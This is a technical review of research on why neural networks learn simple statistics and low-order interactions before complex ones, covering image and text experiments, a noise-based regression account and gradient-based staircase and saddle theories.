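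One task split the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The linear classifier still accounted for about as much after the network had fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared an 18-layer network with small networks of two, four and six layers and found a similar pattern, although the stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks.

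A network can use more complex statistics without computing a more complex function. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed this for a single artificial neuron in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. The neuron separates two categories with a straight line throughout training, but the line's direction depends at first only on the difference between the two category averages, then also on the covariances, and finally on fourth-order statistics. Refinetti and colleagues proposed that networks in general learn in this order, and named this tendency the distributional simplicity bias.

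To test it, they trained the same image classifier, ResNet18, from the same starting parameters on CIFAR-10 and on three copies of it, and measured accuracy on real test images. For the crudest copy, they drew each category's images from a Gaussian distribution with the correct averages and covariances, so the images look like coloured noise. The other two copies came from image generators of increasing quality. The network trained on the Gaussian images was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs for about the first 50 steps. The networks trained on the two better copies matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

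The tests used image generators because no exact copy of intermediate order exists. A cumulant is the part of a statistic that lower-order statistics do not account for. A distribution's non-zero cumulants can stop at order one or two, but not at three or four, because any distribution with a non-zero cumulant above order two has infinitely many. The generated copies therefore differ in overall realism rather than in one controlled order.

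The result held for five architectures, including a vision transformer, and for a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The order of learning therefore doesn't depend on starting from random weights, which agrees with the late rise in interaction order that Cheng and colleagues saw in the pretrained BERT-Medium. But equal accuracy is weak evidence about what the network trained on real images was using, because two networks can both be right 40% of the time on different images.

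### Editing images so that simple and complex statistics disagree

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing the checkpoints on artificial ones. A network that relies only on low-order statistics should label pictures of dogs as goldfish if they are altered to have the low-order statistics of goldfish pictures. It should also still label goldfish pictures correctly after all their higher-order statistics are removed.

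The first test requires changing the low-order statistics while moving each image as little as possible. To change averages and covariances together, Belrose and colleagues used the map

T(x) = A(x − m_P) + m_Q,

where m_P and m_Q are the average images of the original and target categories, and the matrix A turns the first category's covariance into the second's. For a single pixel, A is the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the pixel averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20 in the first category, and 150 with a standard deviation of 10 in the second, a value of 120 becomes 0.5 × 20 + 150 = 160.

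Quantile normalisation is a gentler edit that treats each pixel position separately. A brightness at the 70th percentile of the dog pictures at that position becomes the 70th-percentile brightness of the goldfish pictures there. The edited dog is still easy to recognise, with slightly redder fur and darker grass.

On CIFAR-10, the networks tended to assign the quantile-normalised images to the target category between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps. This tendency peaked at 512 steps, which at 128 images per step is little more than one pass through the 50,000 training images. When the edit also changed the covariances, the ConvNeXt networks chose the target category more than 40% of the time after 1,024 steps. Chance would be 10%, and a network that judged images by their overall look should score well below that, because it would pick the original category.

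For the second test, Belrose and colleagues drew new images from the most random distribution with the required low-order statistics, a method called maximum-entropy sampling. With averages and covariances fixed, this gives the Gaussian noise that Refinetti and colleagues used. Belrose and colleagues also made versions whose pixel values stay within the range of a real image. For the first-order copy, they drew each pixel independently from the values it takes in the real category. Accuracy on this copy peaked earlier and lower than on the second-order copies. On some data sets, a few networks early in training did better on the independent-pixel images than on real photographs.

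As training continued, accuracy on the artificial images fell again, often below chance, so the loss traced a U. The network probably keeps the simple cue but gives other cues more weight, since forgetting would be hard to reconcile with the lasting linear part that Nakkiran and colleagues found. In real photographs, colour and shape usually point to the same category, so a linear classifier continues to account for much of the network's success. In the edited ones, they point to different categories, and late in training the network relies more on shape.

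The strength of the effect depended on the data. For MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, the U was shallow, probably because averages and covariances are enough to produce recognisable pictures. For photographs of house numbers, no network beat chance on the first-order copies. Belrose and colleagues suspect that colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much that average pixel values reveal little about the digit. If so, the networks could hardly have learned to classify the digits from those averages early in training.

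Model size and architecture made little difference. The tests covered five sizes of two recent architectures and a third architecture trained with a different optimiser and no gradual warm-up of the learning rate. They stopped at third-order statistics because the number of statistics grows so quickly with the order. For colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, a full table of third-order statistics would take up nearly eight terabytes.

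### Word frequencies as low-order statistics

Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies play the role in text that moments such as average brightness play in images. An n-gram is a group of n tokens at given positions. If a language has only the words "apple" and "pear", each word can be written as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for apple and (0, 1) for pear, so "apple apple pear" becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Multiplying the number for "the first word is pear" by the number for "the third word is apple" gives 1 when both are true and 0 otherwise, so the average of this product over many texts is the probability of finding both. Every moment of the encoded text is likewise an n-gram frequency, and its order is the number of tokens involved.

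They then generated two kinds of nonsense text from the statistics of the Pile, the dataset on which EleutherAI trained its Pythia language models. In unigram text, each token appears with its usual frequency, independently of its neighbours. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. For Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, loss on both kinds reached a low point between 2⁶ and 2⁸ training steps, unigram loss first, and then rose until about 2¹⁰. Loss on text generated from three- and four-token frequencies did not rise, but the three-token curve flattened at about the same time.

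After 2¹⁰ steps, the loss on unigram and bigram text began to fall again, which had not happened with images. The cause is probably in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up patterns from the text it is given. Early in the training of the largest model, loss was about the same at every position in a nonsense text. Later in training, loss declined over the course of the text, which suggests that the model was using the earlier tokens to identify the kind of text. A low loss on a simple copy late in training therefore no longer shows that the model relies on simple statistics, since it may have adapted to the copy during the test.

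### Text with a limit on interactions

N-grams become impractical beyond a few tokens, because most long sequences never occur twice. To include interactions among more tokens, Rende and colleagues trained transformers to generate the copies. These transformers square their intermediate values between layers. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms in pairs, so each extra layer roughly doubles the number of tokens that can act jointly. A model with n layers can represent interactions among at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, or 3, 9 and 33 tokens for two, four and six layers.

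The simplified copy of TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, started from 620 real passages. The sampling procedure masked one token at a time, and the generator proposed a replacement, which was accepted or rejected by a standard statistical rule. This was repeated until every passage had been gone through 20 times. With interactions limited to three tokens, the output includes "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

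Next, they trained ordinary transformers on the real text and tested them on the copies. A four-layer BERT-style model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens, had nearly the same loss on all the copies for about the first 6,000 steps. Its loss on the three-token copy barely changed after about 10,000 steps. Its loss on the nine-token copy fell until about 30,000 steps, and its loss on the 33-token copy was still falling at 100,000. For a two-layer GPT-style model, which predicts the next token, the loss levelled off on the low-order copies within 500 steps but kept falling on the higher-order ones. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Rende and colleagues tested only the BERT-style model. Its losses on the different copies stayed close for about 20 epochs, and those on the low-order copies levelled off after about 60.

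The researchers' main caveat is that the sampling starts from real passages, and 20 rounds of replacement may not remove every trace of them. They found very similar losses for copies made with 20 and 70 rounds, but they do not rule out leftover structure. Such structure would make the copies more alike, which could account for some of the early overlap between the curves. It would not easily explain why the curves later separate in the expected order.

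The limits of 3, 9 and 33 interacting tokens follow from the simplified architecture, but the generators that Rende and colleagues trained also rescale their intermediate values by an amount that depends on many tokens at once, so the real limits are probably softer. The deeper generators also fit real text better overall, so a model that simply learned better and better approximations of English would show much the same sequence even if the number of interacting tokens was not what mattered. An experiment on artificial sequences partly addresses this objection. The researchers chose the couplings themselves, each among four tokens, and a three-layer model's loss paused first at the level of the best two-token approximation and then at that of the best three-token one.

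### How copies and masking differ

Unlike the masking studies, tests on simplified copies need no baseline value or salience threshold, and they use whole images and passages rather than ten chosen patches or words. They also show which regularities in the data a network relies on, which masking cannot do. But they describe average behaviour over thousands of examples, so they can't show that "never" and "fails" acted together in one sentence, or that a particular image depended on five patches at once. Both methods share the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since a network trained only on photographs was trained on neither Gaussian noise nor images with blanked-out patches.

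The tests on copies measure order in the data, while the masking studies measure it in the network's function on one input, and the two measures can give very different results. The single neuron studied by Refinetti and colleagues computes a weighted sum, so masking one input variable changes the sum by the same amount whichever other variables are present. All interactions measured on that sum therefore have order one at every checkpoint, even though the neuron comes to use fourth-order statistics of the data.

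Conversely, a network could learn a rule early by the standard of the copies even if the rule is a high-order interaction. Suppose a category consists of the inputs in which ten on/off cues are all on, and each cue is on about half the time in the rest of the data. With "off" as the baseline, the rule for the category is a single AND interaction of order ten, the highest possible for ten cues. The averages alone still separate the category well from the rest of the data, because each cue is on about twice as often inside it. The two methods therefore measure different things, and their agreement that simple terms are learned first is real, but neither result implies the other.

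### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats the distributional simplicity bias as an established finding. The largest replication in language models is by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including models with two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They compared the probability each model gave a word with the word's n-gram probability, using real sentences absent from the training data.

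In every model, the predictions correlated best with single-word frequencies early on, then with the frequencies of two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. The correlation with shorter sequences fell as the correlation with longer ones rose, and it fell further in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues also trained a transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV model on identical data in the same order. From step 80 on, the three models' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, so this order of learning is unlikely to be specific to transformers.

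This evidence is correlational, and the measures overlap. When a five-word sequence is too rare to count, the method uses shorter ones instead, so the five-word score contains some of the same information as the others. According to the review, controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence but cost too much for most researchers to try at realistic scale.

The bias also appears in training without labels. A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise, which it learns to do from real images with noise added. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian copies with the same averages and covariances. After that, it did better on the real images. They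 found the same sequence with photographs of faces.

A possibly related effect in OpenFold, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is still unexplained. The model seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions look like flattened versions of its final ones. Biderman and colleagues list it as an open problem whether any existing account of simplicity bias could have predicted this.

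*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) separates pairwise from higher-order information in images more cleanly. An image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as close-ups of a texture, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations between pixels, and the phases hold only higher-order information such as edges. Ricci and colleagues trained a small network to tell cotton from lace, then swapped the phases between the two categories in the test images. At first the swap made no difference, so the network was using amplitudes alone. Later in training, it did worse on the swapped images.

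Ricci and colleagues then asked why the delay was so short, given their proof that phases alone are very hard to learn from when all amplitudes are equal. In natural images, slow waves have much larger amplitudes than fast ones. When they set every amplitude to one, learning started much later. When they instead gave both categories the same natural amplitudes, which were then useless for telling cotton from lace, the network learned from the phases much sooner. A ResNet18 showed the same pattern on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. How soon a network learns higher-order information therefore depends on the rest of the data as well as on the order. A strong simple pattern can speed up the learning of a complex one even when the simple pattern carries no information about the answer.

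## The noise explanation: why high-order terms are fitted late

High-order terms may be learned later because noise in a network's outputs makes them harder to estimate. Quanshi Zhang's group has developed this explanation over several papers, and in 2024 Ren and colleagues based their mathematical account of the two phases on it.

### How noise grows with order

An AND interaction of order k adds and subtracts the outputs for all 2ᵏ subsets of its k variables. Suppose each masked output equals its true value plus a random error with mean zero and variance s², and the errors on different masked inputs are independent. The measured interaction then equals the true one plus a signed sum of 2ᵏ errors. The signs do not matter for the variance, and the variances of independent errors add up, so the error in the interaction has variance

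2ᵏ · s².

The typical size of the error is the square root of this, 2^(k/2) · s. If s is 0.1, the typical error is about 0.14 for a single variable and 3.2 for a set of ten. An interaction with a true size of 1 would be easy to distinguish from the noise at order one, but not at order ten. OR interactions also combine 2ᵏ outputs, so the same calculation applies to them.

### The spindle in untrained networks

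An untrained network's outputs depend on random parameters, so one can try treating them as pure noise. The total strength expected at order k is then the number of sets of that size multiplied by the typical error. For ten variables, leaving out a constant factor, this gives:

| Order | Number of sets | Sets × 2^(k/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 339 |
| 4 | 210 | 840 |
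| 5 | 252 | 1,426 |
| 6 | 210 | 1,680 |
| 7 | 120 | 1,358 |
| 8 | 45 | 720 |
| 9 | 10 | 226 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 |

This pattern is the spindle, which peaks at order six because the number of sets falls by only 17% from order five to six, while the typical error grows by 41%.

In the first 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues proved a slightly different version. They assumed that an untrained network's interactions have the same variance at every order. The total strength at each order is then proportional to the number of sets of that order, and the peak is at order five. Cheng and colleagues use the same unweighted count in their formula for the spindle. The equal-variance assumption contradicts the calculation above, because independent errors in the outputs cannot produce equal variances in the interactions. Both versions predict a spindle, but the position of the peak could show which is right.

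### Learning as a regression with falling noise

To explain training, Ren and colleagues start from the identity that every masked output is the sum of the interactions whose members are all present. They write it as

v(x_S) = Σ w_T · J_T(x_S), summed over all sets T,

where w_T is the interaction of T, and the trigger J_T is 1 if all the variables in T are present and 0 otherwise. Learning on one input then becomes a linear regression. The network has to find weights w_T that reproduce a list of target outputs, y_S, on all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input. The targets are the outputs of the same network at the end of training, so the correct weights, w*, are its final interactions.

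An ordinary regression would return w* immediately, with no intermediate stages. To get stages, Ren and colleagues add noise to the triggers. Each J_T becomes J_T + ε_T, where the ε_T are independent of one another, have mean zero, and have variance 2^|T| · σ². Averaged over this noise, the squared error is

average over masks of (y_S − Σ w_T · J_T(x_S))² + σ² · Σ 2^|T| · w_T².

The second part is a penalty on large weights, and it doubles with each order. Statisticians call this ridge regression, and the best weights have a closed form:

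ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿD)⁻¹ JᵀJ w*.

Here J is the table of triggers, with a row for each masked input and a column for each interaction, and D is a diagonal matrix of the noise variances 2^|T| · σ². The estimate ŵ equals w* when there is no noise, but a lot of noise shrinks all the weights, generally those of high order most.

Ren and colleagues then argue that the random starting parameters are noise that training gradually removes, so each value of σ² corresponds to a moment in training. At the start of the second phase, σ² is large and the best weights are mostly on low-order interactions. As σ² falls, the higher orders catch up. In their account, the network spends the first phase discarding its random initial interactions and settling on the best weights for a large σ². The formula does not describe how the network settles on these weights, so they explain the first phase only in words.

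For the second phase, they look at the matrix that turns w* into ŵ. Each row corresponds to an interaction, and its length measures how strongly the network expresses that interaction at a given noise level. They prove that rows for interactions of the same order have the same length. They also state that the ratio of a lower order's row length to a higher order's is above one and falls steadily as σ² falls. The conclusion depends on this second statement, which they support by computing the ratio for several values of n.

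### A case with two variables

Suppose a trained network outputs 0 when both variables are masked, 1 when either is present alone, and 3 when both are present. Each variable then has an effect of 1 by itself, and their interaction is also 1. To keep the calculation short, hold the blank output at 0. (Ren and colleagues treat it as one more noisy term, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.) The two single-variable weights are equal by symmetry. Call them a, and call the pair's weight b. The quantity to minimise is

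¼ · [2(1 − a)² + (3 − 2a − b)²] + σ² · (4a² + 4b²).

Setting its derivatives to zero gives two equations:

(3 + 8σ²) · a + b = 4

2a + (1 + 16σ²) · b = 3

| Noise level σ² | Single-variable weight a | Pair weight b | a / b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the high noise level of 1, the single variables have reached 35% of their final effect and the pair only 14%. At the low level of 0.01, the single variables have reached their full effect and the pair 79%. The single-variable weights even overshoot slightly, because they compensate for the missing part of the pair's effect. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou et al.) reports that real networks similarly tend to mistakenly represent a high-order interaction as a mixture of low-order ones.

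The pair lags behind partly because of the growing penalty and partly because its trigger is on less often. If the penalty were the same for every weight, at its single-variable value of 2 in the high-noise case, a would be 0.34 and b would be 0.26, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2.6. The remaining difference arises because a single variable is present in half of the masked inputs and a pair in only a quarter. A set of ten is present in one out of 1,024, so leaving out a high-order term adds little to the regression's error. This assumes that every masked input has equal weight, but the image classifiers in these experiments were trained on intact images, in which every trigger is on.

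### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation assumes, but does not show, that gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used in training, acts like a regression with falling noise. Ren and colleagues support this assumption by citing the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a small part of a large network accounts for most of its performance. They acknowledge that it is unclear how σ² depends on training time. Deng and colleagues, whose results concern context size, avoid this problem by measuring how much each actual parameter update contributes to pair effects in contexts of different sizes.

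The match between theory and experiment is also less impressive than it first looks. Since w* comes from the final network, the theory is certain to fit the end of training, and it cannot explain why the network ends up with those interactions. For the earlier checkpoints, Ren and colleagues choose the σ² that gives the best match. A single value still has to fit the strengths at all ten orders, which is a real constraint, and the fitted values do decrease during training. But any other formula that suppresses high orders less and less as training proceeds might fit as well. A stricter test would estimate σ² separately, for example from how much the masked outputs vary between neighbouring training steps, and then predict the curve without further adjustment. It could also compare absolute strengths. The formula predicts that all the weights are small when the noise is high, which the published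 curves cannot confirm because they show only relative strength.

A more basic problem is that the noise calculated at the start of this section doesn't by itself produce a penalty. The size of the error in an interaction doesn't depend on the interaction itself, so the error only adds a constant to the average loss. This doesn't change the best weights, and the regression would still return w*. Ren and colleagues get a penalty by dividing the error by w_T, treating the result as noise in the trigger, and assuming that its variance is 2^|T| · σ² whatever the weight. A larger weight brings more noise only under this assumption, which doesn't follow from the calculation.

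Ren and colleagues also assume that the noise in different triggers is independent, but interactions of overlapping sets are computed from many of the same outputs. If the output errors are independent, the error in one variable's interaction has a correlation of −0.71 with the error in the interaction of a pair containing that variable. They call their assumptions simplifying and rely on the experiments to justify them.

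### Noise in the data

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) study what happens to an interaction when its input changes slightly, as when an object in a photograph rotates or changes shape. They represent such changes by adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each variable. (This σ is different from the one in the regression.) They set each variable's baseline value a fixed distance τ from its original value, in the direction of the variable's average.

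In the simplest case, an interaction is proportional to the product of how far each of its variables is from the baseline. Noise multiplies each of these distances by 1 + ε/τ, up to the sign of ε. The average of this factor is 1, and the average of its square is 1 + (σ/τ)². For k independent variables the averages multiply, so the variance of the whole product is

(1 + (σ/τ)²)ᵏ − 1.

If σ equals τ, the variance is 1 for one variable and 1,023 for ten. Liu and colleagues describe the growth as roughly exponential, but it is close to linear when the noise is small. If σ is a tenth of τ, the variance is 0.010 for one variable, 0.051 for five and 0.105 for ten.

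They tested the prediction on three image networks (AlexNet, VGG-11 and a ResNet) for each of two photo data sets, and on two small networks for tabular census and television news data. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, the variance of the interactions grew approximately exponentially with order. If 0.02 is small compared with τ, the product formula does not account for growth that fast. The rest of the growth may come from differences in the size of the interactions, or from the 2ᵏ outputs that each measurement combines.

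Liu and colleagues argue that a network easily learns features that have a similar effect on all examples of a category. They measured this consistency by dividing each interaction's average effect within a category by its standard deviation. Low-order interactions usually scored higher throughout training. When they compared the interactions at each epoch with those at the end of training, low-order interactions resembled their final values earlier, which agrees with the later two-phase studies. High-order interactions were more sensitive to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause errors.

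Order does not measure how complex something seems to a person. As Liu and colleagues point out, people recognise a large ball as easily as a small one, but a network may need an interaction among many more pixels to check that the large ball is the same colour all over.

This argument explains why high-order interactions might remain weak, but not why they appear late. Photographs vary as much at the end of training as at the beginning, so noise in the data does not fall during training. Explaining the delay requires a source of noise that decreases as training proceeds.

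### Noise in the weights

The closest thing to an experiment on noise uses Bayesian neural networks. In the type the group studied, each weight is a bell-shaped probability distribution instead of a single number, and a prediction averages the outputs of several networks drawn from these distributions. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* argues that this randomness makes high-order interactions harder to learn.

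The researchers first replaced random weights with random inputs. They took an ordinary network with the average weights and added noise to its inputs and early layers, adjusting the amount layer by layer to imitate the Bayesian network. The imitation was close, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) at the last layer of 0.06 to 0.16 for four networks, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a simple baseline. The variance formula for noisy inputs then applies. A regression like the one above, which assumes that different interactions are triggered independently, gives each interaction a weight proportional to its trigger's average divided by its variance, so unstable interactions get small weights.

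The researchers then compared Bayesian and ordinary networks in three ways. They removed the randomness from a trained Bayesian network, added randomness to a trained ordinary one, and trained one network of each kind to the same training accuracy. High-order interactions were much weaker in the Bayesian network each time.

Only the third comparison is about learning, because in the other two the researchers changed the noise after training. Even in the third, they measured the Bayesian network's output by averaging the probabilities from ten sampled networks. Averaging ten independent errors cuts their variance to a tenth, which would weaken noisy high-order terms even if both kinds of network had learned the same thing. Measuring the average output of ten ordinary networks would show how much of the difference comes from averaging. The experiment supports the idea that noise in the weights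 can suppress high-order interactions, but ordinary training has no such noise built in.

### The same noise in Fourier terms

The noise doubles with each order because of the choice of AND terms. A Fourier weight, by contrast, is a signed average of all 2ⁿ masked outputs, so independent errors of variance s² in the outputs give it an error of variance s²/2ⁿ, whatever the degree of the term. *A Primer for the Walsh Transform* (2023), which uses another name for this Fourier transform, explains that the transform is unitary apart from a constant factor. This means it preserves lengths and right angles, so it spreads independent noise evenly over all the terms.

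The noise is the same in both descriptions, but converting Fourier weights to AND interactions magnifies it, doubling the variance with each additional order. An AND interaction of order k is 2ᵏ times a signed sum of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ Fourier weights. Each weight's error has variance s²/2ⁿ, so the interaction's error has variance 4ᵏ · 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ · s²/2ⁿ, which is again 2ᵏ · s².

The predicted order of learning disappears when the regression is repeated with Fourier terms. Over all the masked inputs, the triggers are then uncorrelated, and each has the same penalty strength λ. The best weight is the target divided by 1 + λ at every degree, so simple and complex terms grow by the same factor as the noise falls. The assumption of independent noise therefore cannot by itself explain why networks learn simple functions first.

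Kang and colleagues found that the magnification still matters for measurement. The noise-tolerant version of the method in *Learning to Understand* works with AND terms, but its analysis adds the noise directly to these terms and assumes that they remain large enough to stand out from it. The analysis therefore leaves out the magnification that occurs when the noise is in the outputs.

### Noise shared between masks

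A defender of the noise explanation can reply that real noise is correlated across masks, because a network that misreads an image patch does so in every masked version that shows the patch. Such noise makes complex terms harder to learn in the Fourier description too. Suppose the network misreads each on/off variable with probability p, independently of the others. Each error flips the sign of every Fourier term that contains the variable, so the best weight for a term of degree k is (1 − 2p)ᵏ times its target. With p at 5%, the best weight is 90% of its target at degree one, 59% at degree five and 35% at degree ten. As p falls to zero, the simple terms approach their targets first.

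A network could plausibly misread the variables less as it trains. Before training, its early layers scramble the input, and as they improve, the later layers would receive a cleaner version of each variable. Noise in the inputs and early layers closely imitates random weights, which makes this more credible. But the errors have to affect the variables separately. A change in lighting that alters all the patches together would not single out high-degree terms in the same way.

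Other kinds of shared noise have the opposite effect. Two masked inputs that differ by one patch usually look much alike to a network, so their errors may be similar. In a simple model, the correlation between two errors is multiplied by ρ for each variable on which the masks differ. The error in an AND interaction of order k then has variance

(2 − 2ρ)ᵏ · s².

When ρ is 0, the variance is the original 2ᵏ · s². When ρ is 0.5, the variance is the same at every order, as Zhang and colleagues assumed for untrained networks. When ρ is 0.9, it shrinks by a factor of five with each order, so the high orders are the least noisy. In the Fourier description, any positive ρ makes the noise smaller at high degrees than at low ones.

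The spindle gives some indication of ρ in untrained networks. In this model, with ten variables, total strength peaks at order six if ρ is below about 0.28, at order five if ρ is between 0.28 and 0.65, and at order three if ρ is 0.9. A peak at the middle orders therefore suggests that errors on neighbouring masks are not very strongly correlated before training, although the search for the sparsest AND and OR terms could also move the peak.

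The noise in trained networks is probably different. Kang and colleagues report that a network's output, as a function of which inputs are masked, consists mostly of a few low-degree Fourier terms. If this holds at two neighbouring checkpoints, the difference between their outputs is also mostly of low degree, and so is any noise from small parameter changes. High-order AND interactions would then receive little noise in the second phase, but Ren and colleagues' explanation works only if these interactions receive the most. Comparing the masked outputs of neighbouring checkpoints would show how the fluctuations are spread over the orders.

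## The gradient explanation: how simple terms lead training to complex ones

The noise explanation treats each term of a function separately, as easier or harder to estimate depending on its order, while the gradient explanation connects the terms. Training follows the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. When the starting weights are small, the gradient contains strong signals only for inputs that predict the target on their own. Learning those inputs then strengthens the signals for larger terms that contain them.

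### Signals in the gradient

The theory is simplest for d independent inputs, z₁ to z_d, each equal to −1 (on) or +1 (off) with equal probability. A Fourier term is then the product of its variables. For example, the parity of three inputs is z₁z₂z₃. In a two-layer network, each neuron adds up the inputs with weights w₁ to w_d and an offset, then applies a fixed curved function σ to the total. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs.

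At a small start the output is close to zero, so the error is nearly the whole target y. Gradient descent changes wᵢ at a rate proportional to the average of

y · zᵢ · σ′(total),

where σ′ is the slope of σ. No single input affects the total much, so this average is roughly a constant times the correlation between y and zᵢ. If zᵢ predicts the target individually, its weight starts growing immediately.

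The slope also depends slightly on products of inputs, in proportion to the product of their weights, so a term with k variables gives each variable's weight a signal proportional to the product of the other k − 1 weights. If every weight starts at about 1/√d, that signal is about d^(−(k−1)/2).

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare the target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ with z₁z₂z₃ alone. For d = 100, the weights start at about 0.1. Leaving out constants that depend on σ, the main signals are:

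| Target and stage | Signal for w₁ | Signal for w₂ | Signal for w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, at the start | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| the same, once w₁ is about 1 | already learned | 1 | 0.1 |
| the same, once w₂ is about 1 | already learned | already learned | 1 |
| z₁z₂z₃ alone, at the start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first target, learning each variable makes the signal for the next one ten times as strong. In the second, no weight can grow quickly until the other two have grown, and all three start with a signal of 0.01. Even this slow growth happens only in neurons whose random starting signs fit the target.

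### Staircases and leaps

A function has the merged-staircase property if you can order its Fourier terms so that each one adds at most one new variable. For example, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₃z₄ has the property, but z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ adds two new variables at once. The function z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ also has the property, even though its last term has degree four, because all four variables appear earlier on their own.

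In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), the same authors extended the idea to larger steps. The leap complexity of a function is the largest number of new variables that any term adds, in the order that keeps this number smallest. In z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇, the terms add one, two and four variables, so the leap is four. The paper's main conjecture is that a function of leap k takes about

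d^max(k−1, 1)

training steps, apart from logarithmic factors, when each step uses one new example.

The exponent follows from how weak the signal is. A single example gives a very noisy estimate of the gradient, and averaging N examples reduces the noise by a factor of √N. Detecting a signal of size d^(−(k−1)/2) therefore takes about d^(k−1) examples. Even a strong signal takes at least d examples to detect, because noise affects all d weights.

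With 100 inputs, a leap of one takes on the order of 100 steps and a leap of three on the order of 10,000, though the actual numbers also depend on constants that the formula leaves out. The degree-six product z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ alone needs about 100⁵, or ten billion, steps. Adding the term z₁z₂z₃ to the target reduces this to about 10,000, and adding every step of the staircase reduces it to about 100. Adding these terms does not help methods that only adjust weights on fixed features, such as kernel methods, which need at least on the order of 100⁶ examples in all three cases.

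Leap complexity therefore differs from order and degree. An AND of ten inputs has order ten but a leap of one, because every Fourier term over those inputs is present. Each term has a size of only 1/1,024, because the ten inputs are all on once in 1,024 examples. Learning this AND is still slow because the pattern is rare, but the exponent of d does not change.

The theorems cover much less than the conjecture. The 2022 paper assumes a very wide two-layer network in which each neuron contributes a tiny share of the output. It also assumes that the inputs are independent and balanced, the target depends on a small fixed number of them, the loss is the squared error, and training passes over the data once. Under these conditions, the merged-staircase property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to d, and it is also sufficient except for special choices of the coefficients.

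In the 2023 paper, Abbe and colleagues prove how long learning takes for certain functions of Gaussian (bell-shaped) inputs. They limit the size of the first layer's weights and train that layer before the second, which ordinary training does not do. They also conjecture that reusing the same examples would reduce the number needed to about d^max(k/2, 1), or 1,000 for a leap of three among 100 inputs. Neighbouring pixels and words are far from independent, so none of these numbers applies directly to images or text.

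### Plateaus and drops

A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead to a lower loss. Training slows near a saddle, producing a plateau in the loss, and speeds up once the weights have moved far enough in one of those directions. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics is a sequence of these plateaus and drops. In the leap theory, the network is near a saddle when it has fitted all the terms it can and has only a weak signal for the next variables.

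Abbe and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of 300 neurons and 100 inputs, training both layers together in the ordinary way. The target was made of four nested products, of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The test error fell in stages, after roughly d training steps for the first input, d³ for each of the two leaps of four, and d⁴ for the leap of five. The network can keep changing while the loss is flat. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of noisy parities, cites earlier work in which the signal for a parity grew gradually without affecting the loss.

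Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why saddles of this kind are so common. Any resting point of a narrow network is also a resting point of a wider one, for example when the extra neurons have zero weights. The same holds for convolutional filters and for attention heads, which combine information from different tokens in a transformer. Training of a wide network can therefore pause near the best solution for a network with one unit, then near the best solution for two units, and so on.

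They describe two ways in which a small start keeps these stages apart. In linear networks, each direction of the correlation between inputs and outputs grows exponentially at its own rate. If two directions start at 0.001 and grow at rates of 1 and 0.5, the second has only reached about 0.03 when the first reaches 1. In simplified attention layers, units that start larger pull ahead because each unit's growth rate is roughly the square of its current size (v′ = v²). If two units start at 0.010 and 0.005, the second is still below 0.01 when the first reaches 1.

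These mechanisms lead to different predictions, which the researchers confirmed in simulations. Adding attention heads shortens the plateaus because the largest starting values are then closer together, but widening a linear network has little effect. Large random starting weights weaken or remove the stages. Two-layer tanh networks probably lack these stages in general, because the low-dimensional arrangement that forms early in training does not persist.

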